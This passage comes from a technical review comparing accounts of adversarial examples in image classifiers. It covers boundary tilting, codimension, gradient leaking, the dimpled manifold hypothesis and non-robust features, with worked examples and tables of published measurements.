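The nearest-centroid classifier has the smallest deviation, but it is rarely the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin therefore sort adversarial examples by what the deviation achieves:

- Type 0 examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 examples affect classifiers that deviate no further than the most accurate linear classifier does. They can be the price of higher accuracy.
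- Type 2 examples affect classifiers that deviate further than that. They bring no benefit, because another classifier is at least as accurate and harder to attack.

They tested whether regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small during training, prevents type 2. They reused the black and white half-images but replaced 5 per cent of them with pure noise, so that no classifier could reliably get more than 97.5 per cent right. A regularised SVM deviated by 3 degrees. An unregularised SVM fitted every noise image in the training set and deviated by 87 degrees. If its boundary still passes near the midpoint, the average image is only about 1.6 from that boundary, compared with about 34 from the nearest-centroid boundary. The perturbations for this SVM were faint and looked like noise, even though the classifier was linear.

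They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the deviation angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that strength, the training error fell towards zero, the test error rose, and the weight vector leaned mainly along directions in which the digits vary little. It never leaned along directions in which the digits don't vary at all, because doing so wouldn't help fit the training data. An SVM therefore doesn't produce the tilt of the two-dimensional example with x₂ fixed at zero.

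Two further runs fit the overfitting account less well. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data before training, once pixel by pixel and once along its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. Both classifiers did slightly better on test digits than those trained on raw pixels, with errors of 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. But they deviated by about 86 and 90 degrees, and perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the second. That figure is so extreme because the rescaling magnified rounding errors. A classifier that does better on test data is not overfitted in the usual sense, so a strong tilt can have other causes.

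Tanay and Griffin conjecture that deep networks suffer from type 2 examples, produced by a curved equivalent of tilting. Their evidence is that the perturbations are faint and noisy in both cases. But the GoogLeNet perturbations came from an attack that limits the change to each colour value, which by itself makes perturbations noisy. Tanay and Griffin also concede that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

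### Codimension and examples that leave the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, moved the emphasis from the tilt of the boundary to the amount of room around the data. They call the number of off-manifold dimensions, n − k, the codimension. A classifier resists all perturbations up to length ε only if it is right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The manifold has k dimensions but the tube has n, so classifying the tube correctly is a much bigger task than classifying the data. They proved four main results:

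1. Balls of radius ε around a fixed number of training examples cover a share of the tube that shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. Their bound falls in proportion to (n − k)^(−k/2). Raising the codimension from 100 to 3,000 lowers it by a factor of 30 when k = 2, and by about 6 × 10¹⁴ when k = 20.
2. A learner that is guaranteed to be right only inside balls around its training examples, which is their model of adversarial training, can need at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier to secure the same tube. The proof uses two flat parallel sheets, one for each class.
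3. No boundary is the most robust by every measure of size. For two concentric spheres, the best boundary against L∞ perturbations comes closer to the data in Euclidean distance than the best Euclidean boundary does, by a factor that grows like √n.
4. For the same spheres, a network built from linear pieces needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with n to keep its boundary close to the halfway sphere.

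The covering result shows that training data leave almost all of the tube unconstrained, but not that a network's boundary will lie there. To support that second claim, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell rely on experiments with two circles, of radius 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. Conventionally trained networks became steadily easier to attack as the codimension rose, although the data stayed the same.

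They also measured the direction of the perturbations. In codimension 1, 88 per cent were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, and in codimension 500, 93 per cent were. A random direction would be that close to perpendicular 11 per cent of the time in codimension 1 but practically always in codimension 500, so the second figure shows no preference for leaving the manifold. The first figure is also unsurprising, because each class has its own circle and the shortest path from one class to the other is perpendicular to both. Even the safest boundary, a circle of radius 2, would give perpendicular perturbations. The directions are therefore less informative than the growing vulnerability.

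Stutz, Hein and Schiele distinguished two kinds of adversarial example in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), a distinction that Shamir and colleagues later relied on. They found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. An attacker confined to the manifold can also find adversarial examples, but Stutz and his co-authors regard these as generalisation errors, meaning plausible new images that the network misclassifies. On this view the two kinds have different causes, and an account of how the boundary behaves off the manifold has to explain only the first kind.

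### Gradient leaking

The closest forerunner is *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues, which appeared at a computer vision conference in 2020. They note that if all data lie on the manifold, adding any function that is zero on the manifold to a network's output leaves its training loss and test accuracy unchanged, but can completely change its robustness. They split the gradient of the output into a part along the tangent plane, which the network needs to tell the classes apart, and a perpendicular part, which in principle it doesn't need. Their gradient leaking hypothesis is that the perpendicular part is much larger in trained networks or, equivalently, that the decision boundary is nearly parallel to the data manifold.

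Their drawing nearly reverses the dimpled manifold picture, in which Shamir and colleagues drew a flat data surface and a wavy boundary. Here the data lie on a wavy surface, and the label depends on whether a point is on a crest or in a trough. A flat boundary through the middle separates the classes perfectly and is easy to learn, but a small vertical step crosses it. A robust boundary would have to be perpendicular to the surface and follow every wave, which is harder to learn. Both drawings show the same trade-off between ease of learning and robustness.

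Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis with principal components. On CIFAR-10, the first 300 of the 3,072 components account for about 97 per cent of the variation in the images. For a conventionally trained DenseNet, they accounted for only 4 per cent of the gradient's squared length, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction, so the gradient has a smaller share than chance in the directions in which images vary most. The first 800 components accounted for 27 per cent, about the share expected by chance. On ImageNet, the first 400 components accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of the gradient in four conventional networks, several times more than the 0.3 per cent expected by chance for images of the usual size.

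Principal components describe the whole collection of images rather than the tangent plane at one image, and a curved manifold of 20 or 30 dimensions can spread over hundreds of components. The measurement therefore shows whether gradients point in directions of low variance, which is what Tanay and Griffin mean by tilting, but it is less direct evidence of whether the gradients are perpendicular to the manifold.

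Li and colleagues also removed the low-variance components from the training images and put random noise in place of some of them, so that a network could learn nothing from them. When they kept 800 components, the average perturbation needed to fool a DenseNet rose from 0.09 to 0.21, and the error on ordinary test images rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per cent. When they kept 300, these rose to 0.31 and 16.5 per cent. This is good evidence that low-variance directions contribute to the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples. They do not fully explain it, because a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, withstood perturbations of 0.66 with far less of its gradient in the leading components.

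### The novelty objection

Much of the dimpled manifold proposal resembles ideas in these papers. Tanay and Griffin described a decision boundary close to the data manifold, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell emphasized the abundance of off-manifold directions. Li and colleagues described a boundary parallel to the manifold, with a perpendicular gradient, and gave ease of learning as the reason. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* summarizes Tanay and Griffin's view as a decision boundary close to the data manifold, which also describes the dimpled manifold.

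The June 2021 version does not cite Tanay and Griffin, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, or Stutz and his co-authors, but the 2022 revision cites them all. In the revision, Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had noted the low dimension of the data and the closeness of the boundary, but they object that Tanay and Griffin analysed only the linear case. They add in an appendix that the boundary looks tilted when one zooms in on the region between two data points. They still do not cite Li and colleagues, whose claims are the closest to their own.

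The remark about zooming in is correct, and the wavy boundary from the earlier worked example, z = 0.5 − a · cos(πx), shows why. Halfway between the cat at x = 0 and the guacamole at x = 1, the score is approximately

(z − 0.5) − πa · (x − 0.5),

which is a linear classifier tilted by t = 1/(πa). For a = 0.05, t is 6.4 and the tilt is 81 degrees. At the next crossing, x = 1.5, the boundary leans by the same amount in the opposite direction. A dimpled boundary is thus a chain of tilted boundaries that lean alternately one way and the other.

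But this also weakens the claim to novelty. Tanay and Griffin expected deep networks to have a curved equivalent of tilting, and a chain of alternating tilts is a natural candidate. They did not describe that curved boundary or give a reason, other than overfitting, for it to form.

### Where tilt and dimple differ

Both accounts predict that the shortest perturbation is small and mostly off-manifold, that random noise of the same size is harmless, and that accuracy on natural images reveals nothing about the weakness. They disagree on the following points:

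| | Boundary tilting | Dimpled manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the boundary | Flat in the worked-out theory | Curved, following the data manifold |
| Position relative to the data | One lean, with a single crossing | Below one class and above the other, with a crossing between each pair of neighbouring clusters |
| Distance from an image to the boundary | Grows with the image's distance from the crossing | Roughly equal for all images |
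| Cause | Overfitting | Ease of training |
| Expected effect of regularisation | Removes the strongest adversarial examples and can improve accuracy | Deepens the dimples and makes training harder |

A deep network's decision boundary cannot be literally flat, because a flat boundary, whatever its tilt, could not separate cat and guacamole clusters that alternate across a sheet. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved both towards and away from the image at every boundary point they measured on CIFAR-10. For conventionally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image, so that the boundary wraps around it somewhat like a bowl. A dimple has this shape, but it should curve in the on-manifold directions, which they did not measure separately.

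The distances from images to the boundary could help decide between the two accounts. If the boundary is flat, an image five times as far from the crossing needs a perturbation five times as long, whereas a boundary at constant depth should require perturbations of similar length for all images. Shamir and colleagues assume equal distances when they explain adversarial training, but the distances they measured are averages over many images, which fit either pattern.

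The evidence on what causes tilting is mixed. The SVM experiments show that overfitting can tilt a boundary, and that moderate regularisation then improves both accuracy and robustness. But test accuracy fell when Li and colleagues kept networks from using low-variance directions, so the networks must have learned something there that holds beyond the training set. The dimpled drawing does not suggest this result either, because in it height above the sheet carries no information about the label. Li and colleagues conclude that these directions contain small-scale features, such as textures, that also help to classify new images.

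The clearest addition in the dimpled manifold account is its description of training, in which misclassified images pull the boundary to the manifold before it bends around them. Tanay and Griffin compared only finished classifiers. Li and colleagues followed two networks through training and found that the share of the gradient in the leading components, the directions in which images vary most, was highest after the first pass through the data and then declined. But they measured the gradient's direction, not the distance to the boundary, and they left the mechanism as an open question. Their result also fits poorly with a boundary that starts out parallel to the manifold and simply moves closer, because the first pass turned the gradient towards the leading components.

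## The view that perturbations are real features of the data

Li and colleagues' finding that networks lose accuracy without the low-variance directions suggests that those directions hold information about the labels. A year earlier, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had used such information to explain adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. In their view, a network learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. A perturbation that makes a network label a cat as guacamole would then add patterns that really do predict the guacamole label.

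### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to each image, scaled so that over the real data its average is 0 and its variance is 1. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, they define three terms:

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker changes every image in the most damaging way the budget allows.
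- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make the average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" treats a classifier's score as a weighted sum of features. Ordinary training favours whichever features lower the loss on unaltered images, whether or not they are robust.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel object that it is unclear what makes one feature more robust than another. For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula that answers this. If a feature measures an image's position along one direction, and the data have a standard deviation of σ in that direction, then an attacker with a budget of ε reduces its usefulness from ρ to

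ρ − ε/σ.

With ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, a direction with σ = 10 keeps a usefulness of 0.15, but one with σ = 0.5 drops to −0.8. Non-robust linear features therefore lie in directions in which the data vary little, and Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt in these same directions.

Goh looked for useful non-robust features among the principal components of CIFAR-10's truck and frog images. No single component was both fragile and a good predictor, because the fragile, low-variance components were also the less useful ones. He had to add up many weak, fragile components to get a useful non-robust feature.

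Ilyas and colleagues also showed that changing only the training images can make an ordinarily trained network more robust. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the altered image the training image's label. The altered images contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A network trained ordinarily on them classified 85 per cent of clean test images correctly, and 48 per cent when an attacker could perturb each image by up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95 and 4 per cent.

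This result is hard to explain under the dimpled manifold account, which attributes shallow dimples to ease of training and gives no reason for their depth to depend on the images. Its defenders could reply that the altered images lie on a different surface, but they would have to explain why training produces deeper dimples there. However, the gain was only partial, since with a budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack fell to 22 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the adversarially trained network.

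### Training on mislabelled images

The best-known evidence for non-robust features comes from an experiment with five steps:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and use PGD to find a perturbation, no longer than 0.5, that pushes the network towards that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, many of the images now look like cats with the label "deer".
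4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose each image's target either at random (random relabelling) or by taking the next class in the list (fixed relabelling). Under fixed relabelling, all birds become "cat" and all cats become "deer". They also ran the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

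| Training data | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network correctly classified many real cats, even though the only training images that both looked like cats and had the label "cat" were those whose random target happened to match the original class.

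Fixed relabelling is the harder test because it makes visible features misleading. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a single robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but the attack moves it slightly towards each assigned label, and the new network could learn from that shift in a visible feature. With fixed labels, a cat relabelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9 and a dog relabelled "cat" has −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would classify every real cat as a dog. An accuracy of 43.7 per cent must therefore come from something in the perturbations that outweighs the visible features for many images.

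The result is also evidence that overfitting isn't the whole explanation. If the perturbations used only accidents of the original network's training, the new network would have learned those accidents and failed on clean images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that the features help classify natural images even though people can't recognise them.

Non-robust features could also explain transfer, which Shamir and colleagues leave open. If two networks learn the same fragile features from the same kind of data, a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-relabelling data. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original perturbations after ordinary training.

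### The dimpled manifold explanation

Shamir and colleagues explain a two-class version of the experiment without non-robust features. This version relabels all cats as "guacamole" and all guacamoles as "cat". In this part of their argument, ε is the depth of a dimple rather than the attacker's budget.

1. The original network's boundary passes ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole.
2. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, to a point ε below the boundary, and gives it the label "guacamole". It moves each guacamole up by 2ε and gives it the label "cat".
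3. The moved images form a new, warped surface. In the clinging phase, the new network's boundary moves close to this surface.
4. In the dimpling phase, the boundary bends back by ε, to pass above the images with the label "guacamole" and below those with the label "cat".
5. The boundary is now ε below where the cats originally were and ε above where the guacamoles were, just as in the original network. Clean images therefore get their correct labels.

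The earlier worked example, with cats and guacamoles alternating along the line z = 0.5, makes it possible to check this argument. The original network's score is (z − 0.5) + a · cos(πx), so its dimples have depth a. The attack moves cats down to 0.5 − 2a and guacamoles up to 0.5 + 2a. Let the new network's score be

g(x, z) = (z − 0.5) + b · cos(πx).

A moved cat scores b − 2a, which should be negative, and a moved guacamole scores 2a − b, which should be positive. The new network therefore fits its training data perfectly whenever b is less than 2a. A clean cat scores b and a clean guacamole scores −b, so the network classifies every clean image correctly if b is between 0 and 2a, and every one incorrectly if b is negative.

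In this example, b starts near 2a because the boundary clings to the warped surface, and bending back by the depth of one dimple lowers b to a. But nothing in the training data makes it stop there, since lowering b further improves the score of every training image, even after b passes zero. At b = 0 the boundary is a flat line that separates the moved images perfectly and runs through the clean ones. The explanation works only if training stops bending the boundary in time, so it again needs a reason why dimples stay shallow.

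The two accounts also predict different results for this example. Goh pointed out that mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one produces a feature that meets the formal definition of non-robust. The dimpled score is such a mixture, since cos(πx) predicts the label and z − 0.5 is zero for all real data. Engstrom and colleagues argue that fixed relabelling rules out mixtures of this kind, because the attack reverses only the useless part. The new network would then learn the useful part with the wrong labels and fail on clean images, which corresponds to a negative b. Shamir and colleagues expect a network trained on the same mixture to succeed. The equations allow both outcomes, so the high accuracy neither disproves the dimpled account nor follows from the geometry alone.

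### Shared directions and ten classes

The drawing has only one off-manifold direction, so both networks have to use it. A CIFAR-10 image has thousands, and the new network has no access to the ones the original network used. It can still learn the right directions from its training data if the attack moved many images in similar ways, because position along those directions now predicts the label. If the attack moved each image in an unrelated direction, the new network would have to memorise thousands of separate shifts, which seems unlikely to help it classify new images. The explanation therefore requires directions that many images share, but it does not require the two networks to rely on the same directions before the new one is trained.

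Going from two classes to ten creates a further difficulty. With two classes, a clean cat outside the guacamole region must be in the cat region. With fixed relabelling on CIFAR-10, the perturbed cats are labelled "deer", and a clean cat outside the deer region could be in any of nine others. Picking one of these at random would be right 11 per cent of the time, but the measured accuracy was 43.7 per cent. The new network must therefore also have learned what marks a cat, even though the only images labelled "cat" in its training data were perturbed birds.

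Shamir and colleagues say that with several classes, the "up" and "down" directions of any two decision boundaries are roughly perpendicular to each other. If they were exactly perpendicular, the shift from bird to cat would be perpendicular to the shift from cat to deer, and one could learn nothing about clean cats from the perturbed birds. The explanation works better if each class has its own direction. Suppose these directions are perpendicular to one another and the attack moves an image equally far towards its target's direction and away from its own class's. Then the shift from bird to cat and the shift from a cat perturbed towards deer back to a clean cat both point partly in the cat direction, at 60 degrees to each other.

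But this brings the dimpled manifold account close to the features account it was meant to replace. The cat direction would now indicate "cat" in pictures of birds as well as pictures of cats, as a feature would. The two accounts would still differ on whether clean images vary in that direction.

### Nakkiran's perturbations without features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to build adversarial examples that contain no features of the target class. He trained one network to attack and ten more of the same design from different random starts. Each step of his attack pushed the image towards the target class for the attacked network, while keeping the other ten networks confident of the original class. He then repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2.5:

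| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a freshly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network's accuracy on clean images with their correct labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| New network's accuracy on clean images with the shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new network would give the shifted labels if it had learned the visible features with the wrong names, for example by calling real cats "deer". With ordinary PGD, its answers matched the shifted labels and the correct ones almost equally often. Under an L∞ budget, they matched the shifted labels more often even with ordinary PGD, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. Whether networks trained with fixed relabelling learn the non-robust features better than the robust ones, as Engstrom and colleagues had emphasised, evidently depends on the attack.

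Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network, but the new network learned almost nothing from them about the correct labels. He concluded that PGD tends to find features, but that there are also many adversarial examples that are only faults of one network. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also regarded the result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network could not learn from the perturbations that did not transfer.

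Although the perturbations lacked useful features of the target class, they may have contained features of the original class. The attack kept the ten other networks confident of the original class, which can strengthen that class's non-robust features. The perturbed cats labelled "deer" may therefore have contained extra evidence of "cat", which would help to explain the 70.8 per cent.

Shamir and colleagues do not cite Nakkiran, and his result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. His attack also moved images across the original network's boundary and gave them the target label, so the five steps should again lead to a boundary like the original one. They could reply that most networks share certain off-manifold directions, and that Nakkiran's attack moved the images the wrong way along these while crossing the boundary in a direction specific to the attacked network. That would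 fit all four rows of the table, but it assumes that separately trained networks put cats on the same side in the shared directions. In the metal-sheet argument, the side depends on the random start, whereas in the account of Ilyas and colleagues it depends on the data.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. A linear classifier could withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 to every colour value. A deep network trained to fit 99.9 per cent of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after perturbations of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it began to fit the wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, also found wrong labels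 in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of vulnerability, but removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

### Later work on learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the experiment can work in a simple case, where the network has one hidden layer and the training images are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network labels an input z by the sign of v · z, where v is a weighted sum of the training images, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other. The most effective perturbation of length ε is therefore ε · v/‖v‖ or its opposite, so every such perturbation combines all the training images.

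A new network trained on the perturbed images then has a decision function with two parts. One comes from the mislabelled images, and the other is ε · (v · z)/‖v‖, which always has the same sign as the original network's answer. Because the labels are random, the contributions of the mislabelled images largely cancel. For a typical test image, which resembles many training images slightly and none strongly, the ratio of the second part to the first grows with the square root of the number of training images, so with enough of them the new network agrees with the original.

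The theorem does not cover fixed relabelling, where the mislabelled images all bias the network in the same direction. Kumano and colleagues treat that case only by also assuming that networks focus on non-robust features. Their perturbations must also be much smaller than those commonly used. Kumano later extended the theory in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). If the networks are wide enough, the extended theory holds for any data distribution and no longer requires the images to be nearly perpendicular.

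Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, labelled the results with the target classes and trained new networks on them. This tests the dimpled explanation because noise does not lie near the image manifold, so there is no shifted image surface for the boundary to follow. For Euclidean perturbations, the new networks correctly classified 28 per cent of real MNIST digits and 30 per cent of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Both are about three times the rate of guessing, so the perturbations alone carried some information about the classes. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than guessing. The result for colour photographs is therefore consistent with the dimpled explanation, although Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for the features to carry over.

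A new network trained on photographs in which only a few pixels had been changed reached 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random relabelling, but only 17 per cent under fixed relabelling, which is much harder.

In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) proved that ordinary training on artificial data containing both robust and non-robust features mainly learns the non-robust ones, and that the resulting adversarial perturbations point against those features. This supports the second half of Ilyas and colleagues' argument, that networks will use non-robust features where they exist, but it cannot show that photographs contain them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons to keep them apart.

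### Are off-manifold directions the non-robust features?

Opinions differ on whether the dimpled manifold is a rival to these accounts. Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, treated it as one. In a video of 27 June 2021, he warned viewers that he disagreed with the paper and spent about six minutes on an alternative he called the "stretchy feature model", then discussed why networks would create dimpled manifolds. The video's written description names his model but doesn't explain it. He also published code for his own replication.

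Shamir and colleagues call their account and that of Ilyas and colleagues complementary descriptions of the same phenomenon. They associate the off-manifold directions with non-robust features and the on-manifold directions with the robust features that people notice. In support, they point out that the on-manifold part of a perturbation changes an image in recognisable ways.

The comparison depends on a different meaning of "non-robust". Shamir and colleagues describe non-robust features as "non-indicative", but Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as useful only if it predicts the label. In his 2023 lecture, Shamir gave the brightness of an image's top left corner as an example of an off-manifold dimension, and said it could not conceivably help to tell cats from guacamoles. Such a dimension is not a useful feature of any kind by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

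If the data lie exactly on a flat sheet, no strictly off-manifold direction can be a feature. Height above the sheet is the same for every real image, so its variance is zero. It therefore cannot be scaled to a variance of 1 or help predict the labels of real images.

On a curved surface, the two ideas can partly coincide. Suppose the data lie on the wave z = 0.5 + 0.05 · cos(πx), with cats on the crests and guacamoles in the troughs. The surface is level at every crest and trough, so the vertical direction points directly off the manifold at each image. Height is still a useful feature, because it is 0.55 for cats and 0.45 for guacamoles and so predicts the label perfectly. But it is non-robust, because a vertical perturbation slightly longer than 0.05 moves a cat across the flat boundary at z = 0.5.

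The mislabelled-data experiment also has a simpler explanation here than on the flat sheet. Moving each cat down by 0.1 and labelling it "guacamole" leaves low images labelled "guacamole" and high ones labelled "cat", as in the real data. A new network that learns to use height will therefore classify clean images correctly, without its boundary having to bend back by the right amount. Position along x predicts the opposite labels, so a network that also uses position will make mistakes, which could account for accuracies well below 95 per cent.

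The complementarity claim is therefore plausible for a surface like the one Li and colleagues drew, but not for the flat sheet that Shamir and colleagues use to introduce their account. Even on a curved surface, not every off-manifold direction is a feature. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi showed that networks can also be sensitive in directions in which the data do not vary at all. Nakkiran reversed the division that Shamir and colleagues propose, associating features with the on-manifold part of the gradient and treating the off-manifold part as random, but neither division is exact on a curved surface.

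## Are perturbations more perpendicular to the manifold than chance predicts?

The June 2021 version of Shamir and colleagues' paper makes three claims. They tested only the claim that gradients are perpendicular to the manifold, because they took the other two as already known.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is roughly perpendicular to a surface with far fewer dimensions, so even a random perturbation would usually be roughly perpendicular to the manifold. An angle of 80 degrees between an adversarial perturbation and the manifold is therefore informative only if random directions usually make a clearly different angle.

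### The chance ratio

The norm ratio R is the length of a perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part:

R = ‖d‖ / ‖d_on‖.

R is 1 when the perturbation lies in the tangent plane, and it grows without limit as the perturbation approaches the perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the plane is 1/R, and the on-manifold part accounts for 1/R² of the perturbation's squared length.

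To find R for a random direction, draw n independent numbers from a normal distribution and use them as the entries of d. No direction is special in this distribution, so we can turn the axes until the first k of them span the tangent plane. Then

‖d_on‖² = d₁² + … + d_k² and ‖d‖² = d₁² + … + d_n².

Every squared entry has the same average, so the first k entries hold k/n of the squared length on average. The chance ratio is therefore about √(n/k). The exact average of R is slightly higher when k is small (for example, 7.3 instead of 7 for k = 16 and n = 784), but this doesn't affect the comparisons below.

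In the drawing of a sheet inside a cube, k is 2 and n is 3, so the chance ratio is 1.22. This corresponds to an angle of 35 degrees from the sheet, so a vertical perturbation would clearly depart from chance. But the chance angle is already 85 degrees for CIFAR-10, with k = 26 (the upper estimate of Pope and colleagues), and 89 degrees for ImageNet, with k = 43.

Shamir and colleagues point out that any R above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees with the manifold. A random direction in image space almost always makes an angle that large. They also accept the stricter standard that only an R above the chance ratio shows a preference for off-manifold directions.

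A short attack follows the gradient, so 1/R² is also the on-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. If R equals the chance ratio, the score is on average as steep in an on-manifold direction as in an off-manifold one, and the off-manifold part dominates only because there are many more off-manifold directions. The claim that training develops an especially large perpendicular gradient therefore requires the stricter standard, an R above chance.

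### Measurements on photographs and digits

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel ran PGD on correctly classified test images and projected each perturbation onto a tangent plane estimated with an autoencoder. The classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50, a much deeper convolutional network, for ImageNet. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars and the ImageNet autoencoder only on goldfish and white sharks, so the results for each of these two datasets cover only two classes. The length of the autoencoder's code sets k.

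| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the estimated plane (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| R expected by chance | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| R measured | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Angle expected by chance | 82° | 78° | 81° |
| Angle measured | 74° | 80° | 80° |
| On-manifold share expected by chance | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| On-manifold share measured | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

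The angles and shares are converted from the average ratios. Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than chance predicts, and by less than two degrees. For CIFAR-10, the score was about 15 per cent steeper in a typical off-manifold direction than in a typical on-manifold one. For ImageNet it was about 15 per cent less steep, and for MNIST it was only half as steep.

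The CIFAR-10 result is probably not due to sampling chance. A single random direction would usually give an R between about 4.4 and 5.6, and an average over many independent directions would stay close to 4.9. But the result comes from one network, one autoencoder and two classes. Perturbations for similar images may also share directions, and so not be independent.

For MNIST, Shamir and colleagues suggest that R is low because a linear classifier can classify the digits well. They compare MNIST to an artificial case with flat data and a straight boundary, where the perturbation stayed within the data's surface. They give no explanation for ImageNet.

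The choice of k makes the CIFAR-10 result hard to interpret. Suppose the true tangent plane has 26 dimensions and lies inside the estimated 128-dimensional plane. The larger plane contains 3.2 per cent of the perturbation's squared length, but the measurement does not show how much of that lies in the smaller one. If all of it does, the share along the true manifold is almost four times what chance predicts. If none does, the perturbation is exactly perpendicular to the true manifold.

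The second possibility fits the figures well. A perturbation that had no component along about 30 true tangent directions, and was otherwise random, would have an R of 5.59 against a 128-dimensional plane. Thirty is close to what Pope and colleagues measured. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore compatible with both perfect perpendicularity and its opposite.

This does not help with ImageNet, where the perturbations had more of their length in the estimated plane than chance predicts. Even if little of that length lay along the true tangent directions, more than chance predicts lay along other directions that the autoencoder had learned from real photographs.

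### Attacks confined to the manifold

Shamir and colleagues report three more results that seem to support the perpendicularity claim. The on-manifold part of a perturbation caused only 2 to 8 per cent of its effect on the scores. Attacks confined to the tangent plane needed perturbations about four to six times as long as ordinary ones, while those confined to the perpendicular directions needed perturbations barely longer than ordinary ones.

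All three follow from R if the network is nearly linear over such short distances, as Shamir and colleagues themselves assume. Let g be the gradient of the target class's score minus the original class's score. A step δ changes this difference by g · δ, and the ordinary attack moves along g. It follows that:

- The on-manifold part of d changes the difference by g · d_on and the whole of d changes it by g · d. Since d is parallel to g, the ratio of the two is ‖d_on‖²/‖d‖², or 1/R².
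- An attack confined to the tangent plane can use only the on-manifold part of the gradient, which has length ‖g‖/R. It has to go R times as far.
- An attack confined to the perpendicular directions can use a gradient of length ‖g‖ · √(1 − 1/R²). It has to go 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as far.

The next table compares the reported results with the values these formulas give for the measured R and for the chance ratio. Attack lengths are percentages of the ordinary attack's length.

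| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of the on-manifold part** | | | |
| Reported | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Calculated from measured R | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Calculated from chance ratio | 2.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| **Length of on-manifold attack** | | | |
| Reported | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Calculated from measured R | 368% | 559% | 550% |
| Calculated from chance ratio | 700% | 490% | 648% |
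| **Length of off-manifold attack** | | | |
| Reported | 103% | 101% | 102% |
| Calculated from measured R | 104% | 102% | 102% |
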